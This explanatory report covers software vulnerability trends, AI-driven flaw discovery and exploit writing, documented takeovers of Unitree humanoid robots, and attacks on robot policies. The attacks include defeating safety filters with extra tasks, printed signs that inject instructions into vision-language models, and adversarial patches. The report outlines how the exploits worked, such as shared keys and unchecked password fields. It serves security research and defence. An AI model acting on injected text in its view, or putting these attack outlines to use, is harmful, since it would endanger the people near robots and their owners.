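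In 2022 Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues measured from an earlier point, when a programmer introduces a flaw. They estimated the ages of nearly 6,000 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, using the history of the lines of code changed to fix each one. This method is unreliable for a single flaw but works for averages. The vulnerabilities had been in the code for about four years on average, with project averages ranging from two years in Chromium, the basis of the Chrome browser, to seven in the encryption library OpenSSL.

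Both studies are now dated because they describe searches by people with older tools. In January 2026 Jenny Guanni Qu analysed about 125,000 repairs to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and found that bugs had lasted 2.1 years on average. In drivers for CAN, a wiring standard that connects parts of cars and many robots, the average was 4.2 years. Most of the bugs in her analysis were ordinary ones rather than security vulnerabilities, so her figures don't directly update the earlier ones.

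The average age of flaws when they are repaired also leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, the carefully audited system in which Ozment and Schechter had seen old vulnerabilities slowly become rarer.

### Flaws that attackers are known to use

Google's threat researchers count zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 for 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Of the 2025 zero-days, almost half were in products for businesses, including 21 in security and networking equipment. For the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to companies that sell spyware than to traditional state espionage groups. An attacker who can afford to buy access to a flaw therefore no longer needs the skill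 to find one.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a broader list, which also includes flaws that attackers began to exploit only after a patch came out. The agency added 245 entries in 2025, up from 186 the year before.

The gap between disclosure and exploitation has nearly closed for the flaws that attackers exploit. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, put the average time to exploitation at 63 days for 2018–19 and five days for 2023. For 2025 it estimated minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch. VulnCheck, which tracks such attacks, found that about 29% of the flaws it added to its list of exploited flaws in 2025 had been exploited on or before the day they were published. These figures cover only exploited flaws, and attackers never use most published flaws.

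Google's count has stayed between 60 and 100 for five years, but it covers only detected attacks, so it doesn't show that security has stood still. Charrier and colleagues think 14 zero-days in edge devices, such as routers, is probably an undercount because most of these devices can't run the software that companies use to spot intruders. They see two possible reasons for a fall in detected browser attacks: browsers have become harder to break, and attackers have become better at hiding.

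The totals also depend on the counting method, because one attack on a phone may need three or more flaws, and each is counted separately. By SecurityWeek's breakdown, 44 of the 90 zero-days were in Microsoft, Google and Apple products, which many specialists watch closely. Every zero-day in the 2025 data has since received a patch, so a flaw that the vendor never fixed would not appear. An intruder could use a flaw in a little-known robot for years without adding to any of these totals.

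### Why long-lived machines age badly

A robot maker inherits the flaws in the components it uses. GoAhead, a small web server that gives devices a settings page, runs in hundreds of millions of machines. Cybernews' *Severe GoAhead flaws expose security risks for devices* describes three flaws that researchers reported privately in April 2026. One could make a device accept revoked digital certificates. GoAhead's developer released a fix in August, and the flaws became public on 12 October. Each device maker then had to put the corrected version into its own firmware, test it and send it to customers. John Althouse, whose company found the flaws, warned that a patch for GoAhead "doesn't mean there's a patch available for the devices yet".

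Testing an update takes longer for a robot than for an office program, because a change that slows one message might affect the robot's balance. Owners may also put off an update that takes a working robot out of service.

A device can become less secure even if nobody changes its code. On 20 October 2026, a Mozilla mailing list disclosed that eMudhra, a company that issued certificates vouching for the identity of servers, had created eight of its private keys with too little randomness. Cybernews reports that one key was the number 4. Anyone who worked out a key could issue certificates that other people's devices would accept as genuine. Six weeks later, OffSeq's *Semtech AOS trusts root certificates that chain to eight eMudhra* (2026) reported that Semtech's AOS, an operating system for routers, still trusted certificates from eMudhra.

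Mangum (2026), in *Your MCU Likely Escaped the eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, thought that devices built around microcontrollers (very small, simple computers) had probably avoided the compromise because they often trust only the few certificates they need. But a humanoid's main computer usually runs a full version of Linux, which comes with a long list of trusted issuers.

Chips also have flaws. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, and that some fixes were still pending or unavailable.

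Support also ends on different dates for different parts. The Humble release of ROS 2 came out in May 2022, and its developers plan to support it until May 2027. If a company buys a robot with this release at the end of 2026 and keeps it for eight years, the middleware will be out of support for more than seven of those years unless the maker upgrades it.

### The falling price of a search

Until recently, automated searches relied mostly on fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. AI models can instead read the code, suggest where a rule might fail and write a test. Anthropic says its Claude Opus 4.6 model looked through past repairs for similar mistakes that nobody had fixed. *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (Axios, 2026) reported the company's claim that the model had found more than 500 serious, previously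 unknown flaws in open-source libraries.

Two months later Anthropic published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports what it cost to search for vulnerabilities with a newer model. The researchers gave the model a program's source code in a closed test environment and asked it to find a vulnerability. About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total, or about $20 a run, and found the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other problems.

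The old flaw was in the code that tracks which pieces of a network message have arrived. A crash required one number to pass two tests that looked contradictory: being below a certain limit and above a higher one. Both tests could pass because very large differences between the numbers wrapped round, like a car's mileage counter. An outsider could use this to crash the computer, but not to take control of it. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but the cost of the whole search is a fairer figure because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

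At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, $20,000 would pay for 200 hours of a specialist's time. The $6,700 in bounties for the humanoid takeover would pay for about 335 runs at the OpenBSD price. Finding a flaw in a robot would probably cost more, because makers seldom publish all their source code and someone still has to test the result on the robot.

AI has also reduced the work of turning a flaw into an exploit, which took RAND's private group a median of 22 days. In one test, Anthropic had its models try to exploit flaws in the part of Firefox that runs web programs. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find ways to run code remotely on other computers, and had a complete exploit the next morning.

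These results come from Anthropic, which develops and sells the models. Carlini and colleagues could describe few of the flaws because makers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of them, but they published digital fingerprints of some unreleased findings so that outsiders can check them later. Hired specialists reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. This supports the quality of those reports, but doesn't show how many flaws the model missed.

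The UK government's AI Security Institute independently tested Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person about 20 hours, and no earlier model had finished it. The simulated company had no staff looking for intruders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The test supports the claim that AI can carry out long attacks on poorly defended networks. It provides less evidence about whether AI can find new flaws in well-tested software.

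In October, Anthropic reported further results from an unreleased model that combined several flaws into one attack. Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* describes one such chain that would let someone extract photos from a stolen, locked Android phone. Anthropic also said that Google had assigned 62 vulnerability numbers to the Chrome findings and fixed them all. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* points out that nobody outside the company has shown that the tests can be repeated. A maker's repair confirms that a flaw was real, but not how much the AI did alone or what the search cost. If the results hold up, making an attacker find several flaws in a row offers less protection than it did before.

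### Flaws that cause no crash

Fuzzing works poorly on logic bugs, in which a program breaks one of its own rules without crashing. For example, a robot might check the signature on one update file and then install another. A tester has to know that the two files should be the same to recognise the mistake.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published on 2 December, tested AI models on logic bugs. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the researchers took 21 known bugs from four open-source projects, including the database SQLite. They gave the Claude Mythos 5 model the unrepaired source code. The model had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each run. It succeeded if any input produced different results in the unrepaired and repaired versions. In half of the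 trials, the researchers also told the model which rule the program should follow.

| Method | Found without hints | Found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code and testing ideas | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Arguing informally that the code is correct, and looking for gaps | 8 | 21 |
| AI-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution, which analyses many possible inputs at once | 0 | 2 confirmed |

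The large difference between the columns shows that working out the rule was the hard part. A robot maker's engineers already know many of their program's rules and can give them to the model, whereas an outsider usually has to infer them, so the maker has an advantage if it uses the same tools.

Newer models found more bugs when reading code without hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the improvement may come from memory, because the newest models could recall most of the bugs disclosed by the end of 2024 when asked about them without seeing the code. Newer models still did better on the nine bugs that no model recognised in this check. Sonnet 4.5 found none of them, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. Mythos 5.2 did better on the other 12, finding ten.

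The runs also found what another AI model judged to be 316 other bugs in the old versions. Maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189 of them, which left 127, or 40%, for Anthropic to report. The overlap suggests that people and AI models often find the same flaws, so a secret collection of exploits might lose its value faster than RAND's did. But maintainers had years to find those 189, and not all bugs in a library are useful to attackers.

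Anthropic then searched current software for new flaws. It found one in macOS that let someone already using the computer gain root access, and more than 100 in a Linux component that decides whether programs are safe to run in the kernel. Such cautious checkers avoid the limits set by Rice's theorem, but they are programs and can have bugs themselves. The compiler for Rust, a memory-safe language, is another kind of checker, and it has had several dozen bugs.

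### The Caliptra flaw

Caliptra is an open-source design for a root of trust. EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust* explains that it gives processors, AI chips and network chips from different makers a common way to prove their identity and report what software they started. The flaw Anthropic found was in Caliptra's firmware-update process and could let the root of trust run unverified firmware. Help Net Security reports that Caliptra's developers had repaired the flaw before Anthropic announced it.

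Public records describe two similar Caliptra flaws from 2026, though it isn't clear that either is the one Anthropic found. NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a design that failed to check the memory location supplied for new firmware. An attacker who had already broken into another part of the chip could therefore change the firmware after Caliptra had verified it. Lutra Security's *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (2026) traces the other flaw to code that misread the result of one of its own checks. Versions 2.0.2 and 2.1.1 fixed this second flaw.

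According to the government entry, the first flaw is in Caliptra's ROM. As with Apple's and Nintendo's start-up flaws, an update can't correct it in chips already made, though other software might be able to block the attack.

These flaws in Caliptra count against the idea that a small, public and carefully designed root of trust will be free of flaws. They don't show that anyone can break into a humanoid, because Caliptra is meant mainly for data-centre chips. In Anthropic's case, though, the people who found the flaw reported it, and the maker fixed it before the details became public.

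### Getting repairs to the machine

Makers can benefit from AI searches for bugs before they sell anything. They have the private source code, can search every new version, and can delay a release until they have fixed the bugs they find. Amazon Web Services says its tool, which combines AI prompts with mathematical reasoning about code, found about 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects, according to iTnews' *AWS unveils new software bug finder*. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Neither number shows how many of the problems an attacker could have used. Anthropic could also repair its own computers directly, while a robot maker has to get fixes to machines in other people's homes and workplaces.

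ZenML's *AI-Powered Vulnerability Discovery and Patching at Scale* (2026) reports that vulnerability findings in Firefox increased twentyfold in April 2026, and that checking and fixing flaws now holds teams back more than finding them does. Cosandal and colleagues' queueing model shows why a maker in this position may gain more from extra repair staff than from another search for flaws.

Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that only 127 of the 255 robot entries in the open database of robot and drone weaknesses, about half, had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. Makers may have fixed some of the others without announcing it, so the true share could be higher. If 80% of owners install every update, a maker that fixes 90% of its known flaws leaves each flaw open on 28% of its robots on average, while a maker that fixes half leaves each open on 60%.

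Publishing a repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn known flaws that many users hadn't yet patched into working exploits. Robots that install the update quickly are protected, but those that are offline, awaiting approval or out of support become easier to attack.

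## Taking control of a humanoid's computers: what security tests found

A humanoid has the flaws of the ordinary software it runs, and its maker can add new ones. Security researchers buy robots and attack them to learn whether an intruder could use these flaws to control the machine.

The first such tests are about a decade old. In *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015), Bonaci, Herron and colleagues attacked the Raven II, a research robot that a surgeon operates over a network. While volunteers used it to move small blocks, the researchers delayed, dropped or altered their commands, which made the arms hard to control. They could also take over the robot completely, or keep triggering its emergency stop so that nobody could use it. In 2017 the security firm IOActive reported nearly 50 flaws in robots and robot software from six makers, including SoftBank's humanoids Pepper and NAO. Common causes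 were missing login checks, unencrypted messages and weak factory settings, all of which researchers found again in newer humanoids.

### Inside the Unitree G1

For his 2025 study of the G1, Mayoral-Vilches opened the robot, copied its stored software and watched its programs and network traffic while it ran. *Cybersecurity AI*, a shorter paper by Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), adds results from two independent researchers. They found exposed connectors for testing circuit boards inside the body, which could help someone with physical access. They also found that the robot's programs exchange messages without encryption, so anyone on the same local network can collect them, including sound from the microphones, video and laser scans of the room.

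Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe two layers of encryption around the G1's configuration files. Every G1 shares the same key for the outer layer. The inner layer scrambles each file with numbers from a simple generator, in which each number determines the next. The generator's starting value has 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possibilities, so someone making a million guesses a second could try them all in about 72 minutes. The inner layer remained unbroken mainly because nobody had finished the work. The researchers considered such a search feasible but did not complete it, and they hadn't fully worked out how the robot calculates the starting value from its own identifiers.

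The researchers also recorded what the G1 sends to outside servers. The robot connected to two servers within five seconds of starting and reconnected within seconds whenever a connection failed. On 9 September 2025 they captured ten minutes of data before the robot encrypted it. Every five minutes, the robot sent a report of about 4.6 kilobytes on its battery, its orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, and the programs it was running.

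According to the abstract of Mayoral-Vilches' longer report, the robot also sent sound and images. The robot has software for streaming video to the cloud, but in the shorter paper the researchers write that their limited inspection could not confirm that it was sending recordings of its surroundings.

The traffic figures leave it unclear what data the robot sent. A 4.6-kilobyte report every five minutes averages about 0.12 kilobits a second, but the researchers measured about 1,030 kilobits a second on one connection, more than 8,000 times as much. The higher figure may come from a short burst, or the robot may have sent data that the paper does not describe. The researchers argue that sending data without telling the owner breaches European data-protection law. That law covers information about identifiable people, so their case depends heavily on whether the robot sent more than joint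 temperatures and battery levels.

In another test, they ran an AI hacking agent on the G1's own computer. The agent listed the robot's connections, then planned attacks on Unitree's servers. A server rejected its anonymous login, and the researchers chose not to log in with the robot's own credentials for ethical reasons. The test shows that an intruder could use a humanoid as a base for attacking other computers, but not that an attack on Unitree's servers would have succeeded. Alias Robotics, which Mayoral-Vilches founded, develops the agent, so it has a commercial interest in the paper's conclusion that humanoids need AI-based defences of this kind.

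### UniPwn

The most serious flaw in the G1 in 2025 was in the Bluetooth service that helps owners connect a new robot to Wi-Fi. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who found it, called their attack UniPwn. Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) describes three basic mistakes behind it:

1. The robots encrypted Bluetooth set-up messages with a key stored in their software, and it was the same key in all of them.
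2. To pass the login check, a user only had to send one fixed word, encrypted with that key.
3. The robot inserted the Wi-Fi name and password into a system command without checking them. An attacker could therefore enter a command of his own in place of a password, and the robot would run it with root access.

Checking the Wi-Fi details would have prevented the root access even with Unitree's other two mistakes in place, but an intruder could still have changed the robot's Wi-Fi settings.

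The flaw affected several models because they share much of their software. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* traces the firmware of all Unitree robots to a single codebase, MIT Cheetah. Makris and Finisterre warned of a worm, but the example they published only restarts the machine. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* says any real spread would depend on how owners set up and update their robots.

IEEE RAS reports that Makris and Finisterre contacted Unitree about the flaw in May 2025 and that the company stopped replying in July. They published the flaw on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree announced that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would send them to users soon. Makris was also worried about police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a vulnerable robot dog and had ignored his attempts to warn them.

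Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to keep their robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth until the fixes arrived. But he said that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real", so an ordinary owner could do little without the maker's help.

### Seven days with a robot dog

Researchers seldom publish how long a break-in took, but Laflamme's account of attacking the Go2, Unitree's robot dog, includes dates. The robot arrived on 24 October 2025, and two days later he and his colleague found their first way in. On 30 October, Unitree asked them to test a newer version of the firmware. Their attack no longer worked, but they found another the same day.

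Both attacks exploited a feature that lets owners program the robot's actions. In the older firmware, anyone who could reach the robot's internal messages could send it a program, and the robot would run it with root access. In the newer version, the pair altered ready-made actions stored in the phone app, which the robot also ran with root access. The planted program stayed on the robot and started whenever someone pressed a chosen combination of buttons on the remote control.

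If both men worked ten hours a day, they spent about 140 hours on the two attacks, including about 40 on the first. At an illustrative $100 an hour, the first attack would have cost about $4,000 and the two together about $14,000. Starting from nothing would have taken longer. A community of Unitree owners had already published a way to unlock the robot, and the pair installed a version of the firmware on which UniPwn still worked so that they could look inside. Each published attack can make the next one cheaper, even after the maker has repaired the flaw in its current software.

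Unitree handled this report better than the one about UniPwn. It replied within a day, and in November it opened an official channel for reporting flaws. However, someone shared the pair's confidential report outside the company, and a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory posted it on X, apparently by mistake. Unitree issued updates on 24 February 2026, almost four months after the first report. Laflamme thinks the company will probably leave the first flaw unfixed in the EDU version, which it sells to developers, because of what those customers need the robot to do.

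### The Darknavy demonstration

In a demonstration at GEEKCon, a Chinese security event, in 2025, Darknavy, a security firm based in Singapore and Shanghai, took control of a Unitree humanoid. Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* describes what a reporter saw when Darknavy researcher Qu Shipei attacked the robot. After about a minute, the light on the robot's head turned from blue to red and it stopped responding to its controller. At Qu's command, it then rushed towards the reporter, swinging its fist. A colleague explained that the attacker first gains control remotely, then bypasses the official controller to command the motors directly.

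Darknavy took a minute to carry out an attack it had prepared earlier, so that figure does not show how long an attacker would need in total. A better guide is the hour its team took to gain control of a four-legged robot from another Chinese maker, Deep Robotics, while testing the low-level security of such robots. That team specialises in this work, and others might need much longer.

*Skynet Starter Kit* is the nearest thing to a first-hand account of the humanoid attack. It is the abstract of a talk that Qu and two colleagues gave at a Chaos Computer Club congress in December 2025. The team looked for ways into the robot through its hardware connections, short-range radio and the internet, and also attacked the AI agent running on it. They warn that attackers could watch live camera video or use the robot's body as a weapon.

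The team's G1 was the basic model, which a person steers by remote control, according to ZEUS News' *39C3, il kit di sviluppo per Skynet* (2026). The columnist thinks the attack would probably also work on the autonomous version, because it uses functions both versions share. He also observes that Unitree relied heavily on hiding its code from people who might copy it, but left other security features of the robot's chips and software unused.

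### UniBLEed

On 27 August 2026, Laflamme published UniBLEed, two ways of gaining root access to the G1 EDU. He had spent about three months on the robot. Three months of full-time work would be about 500 hours, more than three times the estimate for the Go2.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists three weaknesses that an attacker on the robot's local network can combine. Anyone on the network can send messages to the robot's internal programs without logging in, and any program on the robot can read a key that should be private. The third weakness is in the service that runs the robot's AI chatbot, which accepts files for the chatbot to learn from and saves them wherever their file names specify, without checking the location. An attacker can therefore put a program in a folder from which another service will run it with root access.

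The other route begins over Bluetooth and passes through Unitree's cloud. Paganini describes the links:

| Link | What failed | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth service | It gave the robot's encrypted key to any nearby device | A key that only Unitree's servers could decrypt |
| Unitree's cloud | It decrypted the key for any logged-in user, without checking who owned the robot | Access to the robot's Wi-Fi set-up commands |
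| Wi-Fi set-up program | It copied text from an overlong password into a settings file | A robot that joined the attacker's Wi-Fi network |
| Bluetooth service | It accepted more data than fitted in the memory set aside for it | Root access |

In the last step, the extra data overwrote nearby memory that determined what the program would do next. Operating systems make such attacks harder by loading programs at unpredictable memory addresses. Laflamme used the flaw in the chatbot service to find the right address. Fixing that service would therefore probably make the Bluetooth route less reliable too.

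The Bluetooth route is harder than the network route. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates the attack's complexity as high and its severity as 7.7 out of 10, compared with INCIBE's 8.7 for the network route. But a stranger in the street is more likely to be within Bluetooth range than on the robot's network.

An intruder with root access to the G1, which weighs about 40 kilograms, could use its cameras and microphones, replace the AI models that guide it, or turn off its collision detection. Laflamme also showed that one hacked G1 could attack another, though he tested this with only two robots in one room.

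A worm using UniBLEed could have spread only as long as Unitree's servers kept decrypting keys for it, because each new robot it attacked had a different key. UniPwn had no such limit, since every robot used the same key and an infected robot already had what it needed to attack the next one. Unitree could therefore stop the demonstrated UniBLEed attack on every robot at once by changing its servers, without owners having to install anything.

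Unitree made this change in July 2026, about two months after Laflamme reported the flaw and before he published it. Paganini reports that Laflamme considered the company's cooperation close to ideal. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), an attacker now needs either an account linked to the target robot or a copy of its key. Anyone who collected keys before July might still have them. The change also doesn't fix the chatbot service, which an attacker can reach from the local network without Unitree's cloud.

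Reports differ on whether Unitree has repaired the robot's own software. Fakti.bg's *Serious security flaw in humanoid robots could lead to a “machine uprising”* states that the company had already released initial updates. The Hacker News could not verify any repaired version when it published its article on 28 August. In the most recent account, published by Modern Robotics & A.I. on 4 December, Laflamme says that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. This version reportedly blocks the attack, but he had not checked this himself. Owners can therefore be fairly confident that the cloud repair stops the attack Laflamme demonstrated, but less confident that the flaws inside the robot are gone.

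### Scoring three robots on paper

Surve and colleagues tried to compare humanoids without breaking into them. They had chosen the 89 studies in *SoK* from 530 papers in four research databases. They then built a table pairing each of the 39 attacks with each of the 35 defences, 1,365 cells in all, and weighted the results by risk. They used the table to score Pepper, the G1 EDU and Digit, which is made by the American company Agility Robotics. The scores ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%.

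They tested their method with Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied numbers. This can show whether the scores depend too heavily on particular weights, but someone would have to attack robots with different scores to find out whether those with higher scores take longer to break into.

Mayoral-Vilches objects that the field is too young for such a system. Most of the 89 studies examine one weakness at a time, such as a laser sensor that an attacker can fool, and there were no major attacks on humanoids to learn from. He points to earlier tests of industrial robot controllers, where researchers found backdoors and ways around the login that he thinks no abstract model would have predicted.

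An overall score can also hide a single disastrous flaw. If the 39 attacks counted equally, a robot that stopped 38 would score 97%, but an intruder could still take it over with the remaining one. A defence may also be present but useless. The G1 encrypted its Bluetooth messages in 2025, which would satisfy many checklists, but anyone who knew the shared key could get past the encryption.

The method is more useful for finding defences that a design lacks. For example, Surve and colleagues found well-documented attacks on the way robots interact with people, but few tested defences against them. A difference of 40 percentage points between two robots may reflect a real difference in design, but it doesn't measure the difference in their chance of a break-in.

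### Avoidable mistakes and a narrow sample

Programmers already know how to prevent nearly all of the flaws behind these takeovers. A maker can give each robot its own key, check who owns a robot before releasing that key, and check the size of incoming data before storing it. Paganini points out that the memory flaw in UniBLEed is of a type decades older than humanoid robots. The ZEUS News columnist thinks Unitree could have avoided the flaws Darknavy found by spending a little money at the right stages of development. The attackers of the G1 and the Go2 did not have to break a strong cipher or extract a key from a protected chip, so these tests provide little evidence about how long a carefully designed humanoid would resist attack.

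Still, correcting known mistakes may not be enough. Eleven months after UniPwn, UniBLEed used the same Bluetooth set-up function. Some of the exposure is also hard to remove because it comes from functions the robot needs to be useful. A new robot has to accept Wi-Fi details from someone before it has a secure connection to anyone, and a robot for developers has to run programs that its maker has never seen.

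The G1 may have become harder to break into. UniPwn needed little more than a shared key and an unchecked password field, while the Bluetooth route in UniBLEed needed a flaw in the cloud and several more in the robot. But this comparison is weak evidence, because different people found the two attacks and may have had different amounts of time and skill.

Almost all of the recent evidence about humanoids comes from Unitree's products. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE RAS that researchers concentrate on the company because its robots are available and affordable. Its G1 costs about $20,000. Many competing humanoids work only in small pilot projects, where outsiders can't easily take one apart. *SoK*, for example, infers possible weaknesses in Tesla's Optimus from the robot's design and from research on other AI systems.

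Unitree's record may therefore look worse than its competitors' partly because more people have tested its robots. The few broader tests suggest that the problem isn't confined to one maker. *SoK* cites a study in which researchers attacked 15 robotic platforms that used ROS and found 114 security issues, an average of 7.6 per platform. For most humanoids other than Unitree's, a lack of published flaws may only mean that no independent researcher has been able to look for them.

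## Changing a robot's behaviour through its inputs or its learned model

All of these takeovers relied on flaws in the robots' ordinary software. If a learned policy controls the robot, an attacker may be able to change its behaviour without finding such a flaw. Anyone who controls what the robot sees or hears can influence its movements. A valid digital signature shows that the policy came from the maker and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it will behave well in every situation. A large set of numbers, called weights, determines how the policy responds, and further training changes these weights.

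Researchers have tested such attacks in simulations, staged demonstrations and physical trials. A staged demonstration shows that an attack can work on a real machine, but researchers need repeated runs to measure how often it succeeds.

### A harmless request that defeats the safety filter

A safety filter should replace a dangerous command with the closest permitted one, whatever caused the danger. In October 2026, Bao and colleagues showed that a user with no special access could defeat seven such filters by asking the robot to do an extra task.

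The filters differ in how quickly they make the danger score φ fall. The Safe Set Algorithm requires φ to fall at a fixed rate, while the Sublevel Safe Set algorithm requires a faster fall when φ is higher. Control barrier functions limit changes in φ even while the robot is safe. The other four filters are variants that relax the limit if no command can satisfy it.

A filter can fail because the required rate is too low. If commands set the robot's acceleration, φ also has to include its speed:

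φ = required distance − actual distance + k × approach speed

Braking lowers φ, so φ can fall at the required rate while the robot's hand is still moving towards an obstacle. In an invented example, the required distance is 5 centimetres and k is half a second. When the filter first steps in, the hand is 10 centimetres away and approaching at 60 centimetres a second, so φ is 5 − 10 + 30 = 25. The outcome depends on the required rate:

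- If φ must fall by 20 a second, the hand hits the obstacle in less than a quarter of a second.
- At 54 a second, the hand stops 2 millimetres short.
- At 60 a second, it would stop 8 millimetres short, but the arm would first have to brake at 240 centimetres per second squared. If its motors can manage only 230, no command meets the requirement.

The filters also work out only the next command. A command that is safe now can move the robot into a position from which it has no safe way out. An attacker therefore looks for an extra task that meets three conditions:

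1. The robot can complete its original task if nobody interrupts it.
2. The robot can also complete the extra task.
3. If it does the extra task first, it fails at the original one.

In one simulated case, the robot had to move its right hand from below an obstacle in front of its chest to a point on its left. The extra task sent the hand to the right of the obstacle first. On the way back, the arm was moving too fast for the Safe Set Algorithm to turn it away in time. Raising the required rate prevented the collision, but raising it further made the filter fail again. The part of the arm nearest the obstacle switched between the wrist and the elbow, which can't move away equally fast, and the filter could no longer find a permitted command.

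Bao and colleagues first looked for a working attack on each of the seven filters in simulations with a single obstacle, whose position they also chose. They found one for every filter. They then selected 35 scenarios, five per filter, from SPARK, a public collection of simulated humanoid tasks. In each, they already knew that an extra task would cause a failure. Their search tool, SIREN, had 125 tries per scenario and concentrated on areas where earlier tries had come closest to a collision.

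SIREN found three times as many attacks as a random search according to the paper's abstract, but 1.86 times as many according to its introduction. The results support the lower figure, since SIREN found 3,277 attacks and the random search found 1,760. The results table also lists 40 scenarios instead of 35. The table's success rates, 65.5% and 35.2%, fit 40 scenarios with 125 tries each, so 35 may be a mistake or the table may include five extra runs.

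The random search also found an attack in every scenario, and about one in three of its tries worked, so an attacker with an accurate simulation would hardly need a clever search tool. But the researchers had selected these scenarios because they were vulnerable. They write that many other scenarios have no successful attack, and that they can't estimate how common the vulnerable ones are. They also counted an attack as successful if the robot got stuck, so some of the attacks may not have caused a collision.

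The researchers randomly picked one attack per filter and repeated it on a real Unitree G1. They used only the robot's upper body and a stationary obstacle, partly because an accident could have cost $50,000. All seven filters failed as they had in simulation. The test shows that the attacks can work on a real humanoid, but one attack per filter is too few to estimate a success rate.

The attacker also has to know the filter's settings, the position of the obstacles and the robot's next task. Bao and colleagues add that makers have not yet built these filters into their robots' default settings. A maker that adopts one could block most such attacks by not letting anyone insert a task among those already scheduled, though this would make the robot less flexible.

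### Signs and patterns in the robot's view

Some robots use a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, to decide what to do. Such a model may treat words in the scene as instructions. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this with a small robotic vehicle. They parked a second vehicle in front of it, so the correct order was to stop, and put up a printed sign telling it to proceed. They photographed the scene with the onboard camera in different lighting and positions, and counted how often each of two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL, gave the order to proceed.

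GPT-4o's explanations sometimes included the risk of a collision, but it still ordered the vehicle to proceed because of the sign. In a simulation where a drone had to choose a landing place, plain black-and-white signs worked on GPT-4o 25.5% of the time, and adjusting their appearance raised this to 72.75%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked on a simulated car, so people nearby might not understand the sign misleading it.

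A robot that ignored all written text would also miss genuine warnings. Burbano and colleagues point out that a household robot could accept instructions only from people it recognises, whereas a robot in a public street has to respond to strangers.

At a Taiwanese security conference in 2026, the security company VicOne gave a staged demonstration with a robot dog. The dog normally made a heart shape with its front legs when it saw a picture of a smiling woman. When a researcher put a flyer with words about fighting in front of the picture, it threw a punch instead, according to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*. VicOne, which sells protection for robots, had trained the dog's model itself and gave no success rate.

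Other attacks use a printed pattern, called an adversarial patch, that means nothing to people. Attackers usually design it on a copy of the robot's policy by calculating which changes to the image push the policy towards the wrong movement. This is practical because many robot policies, including the widely used OpenVLA, are free to download.

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports a trial with a real industrial arm that ran OpenVLA. The researchers put an 18-centimetre patch in view of an overhead camera and ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes a more precise attack, in which a patch on the wall made a small hobby arm pick up a watch instead of a toy bee. In *Hidden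 in Plain Sight* (2026), researchers tested patches on OpenVLA in simulation, with and without full access to the model. In a demonstration, a real arm also stopped when they held up a patch and carried on when they took it away, but they gave no success rate.

The table shows how often each robot did what the attacker wanted.

| Robot | Evidence | Attacker's aim | Without the attack | With the attack |
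|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vehicle with GPT-4o | Physical trial, judged from photos | Order to proceed | 4% | 88% with the sign on the other vehicle, 93% beside it |
| Small vehicle with InternVL | Physical trial, judged from photos | Order to proceed | 17% | 54% on the vehicle, 42% beside it |
| Drone with a vision-language model | Simulation | Landing on a roof covered in debris | 0% | 92% |
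| Industrial arm with OpenVLA | Physical trial, two tasks | Failed task | 28% and 42% | 88% and 92% |
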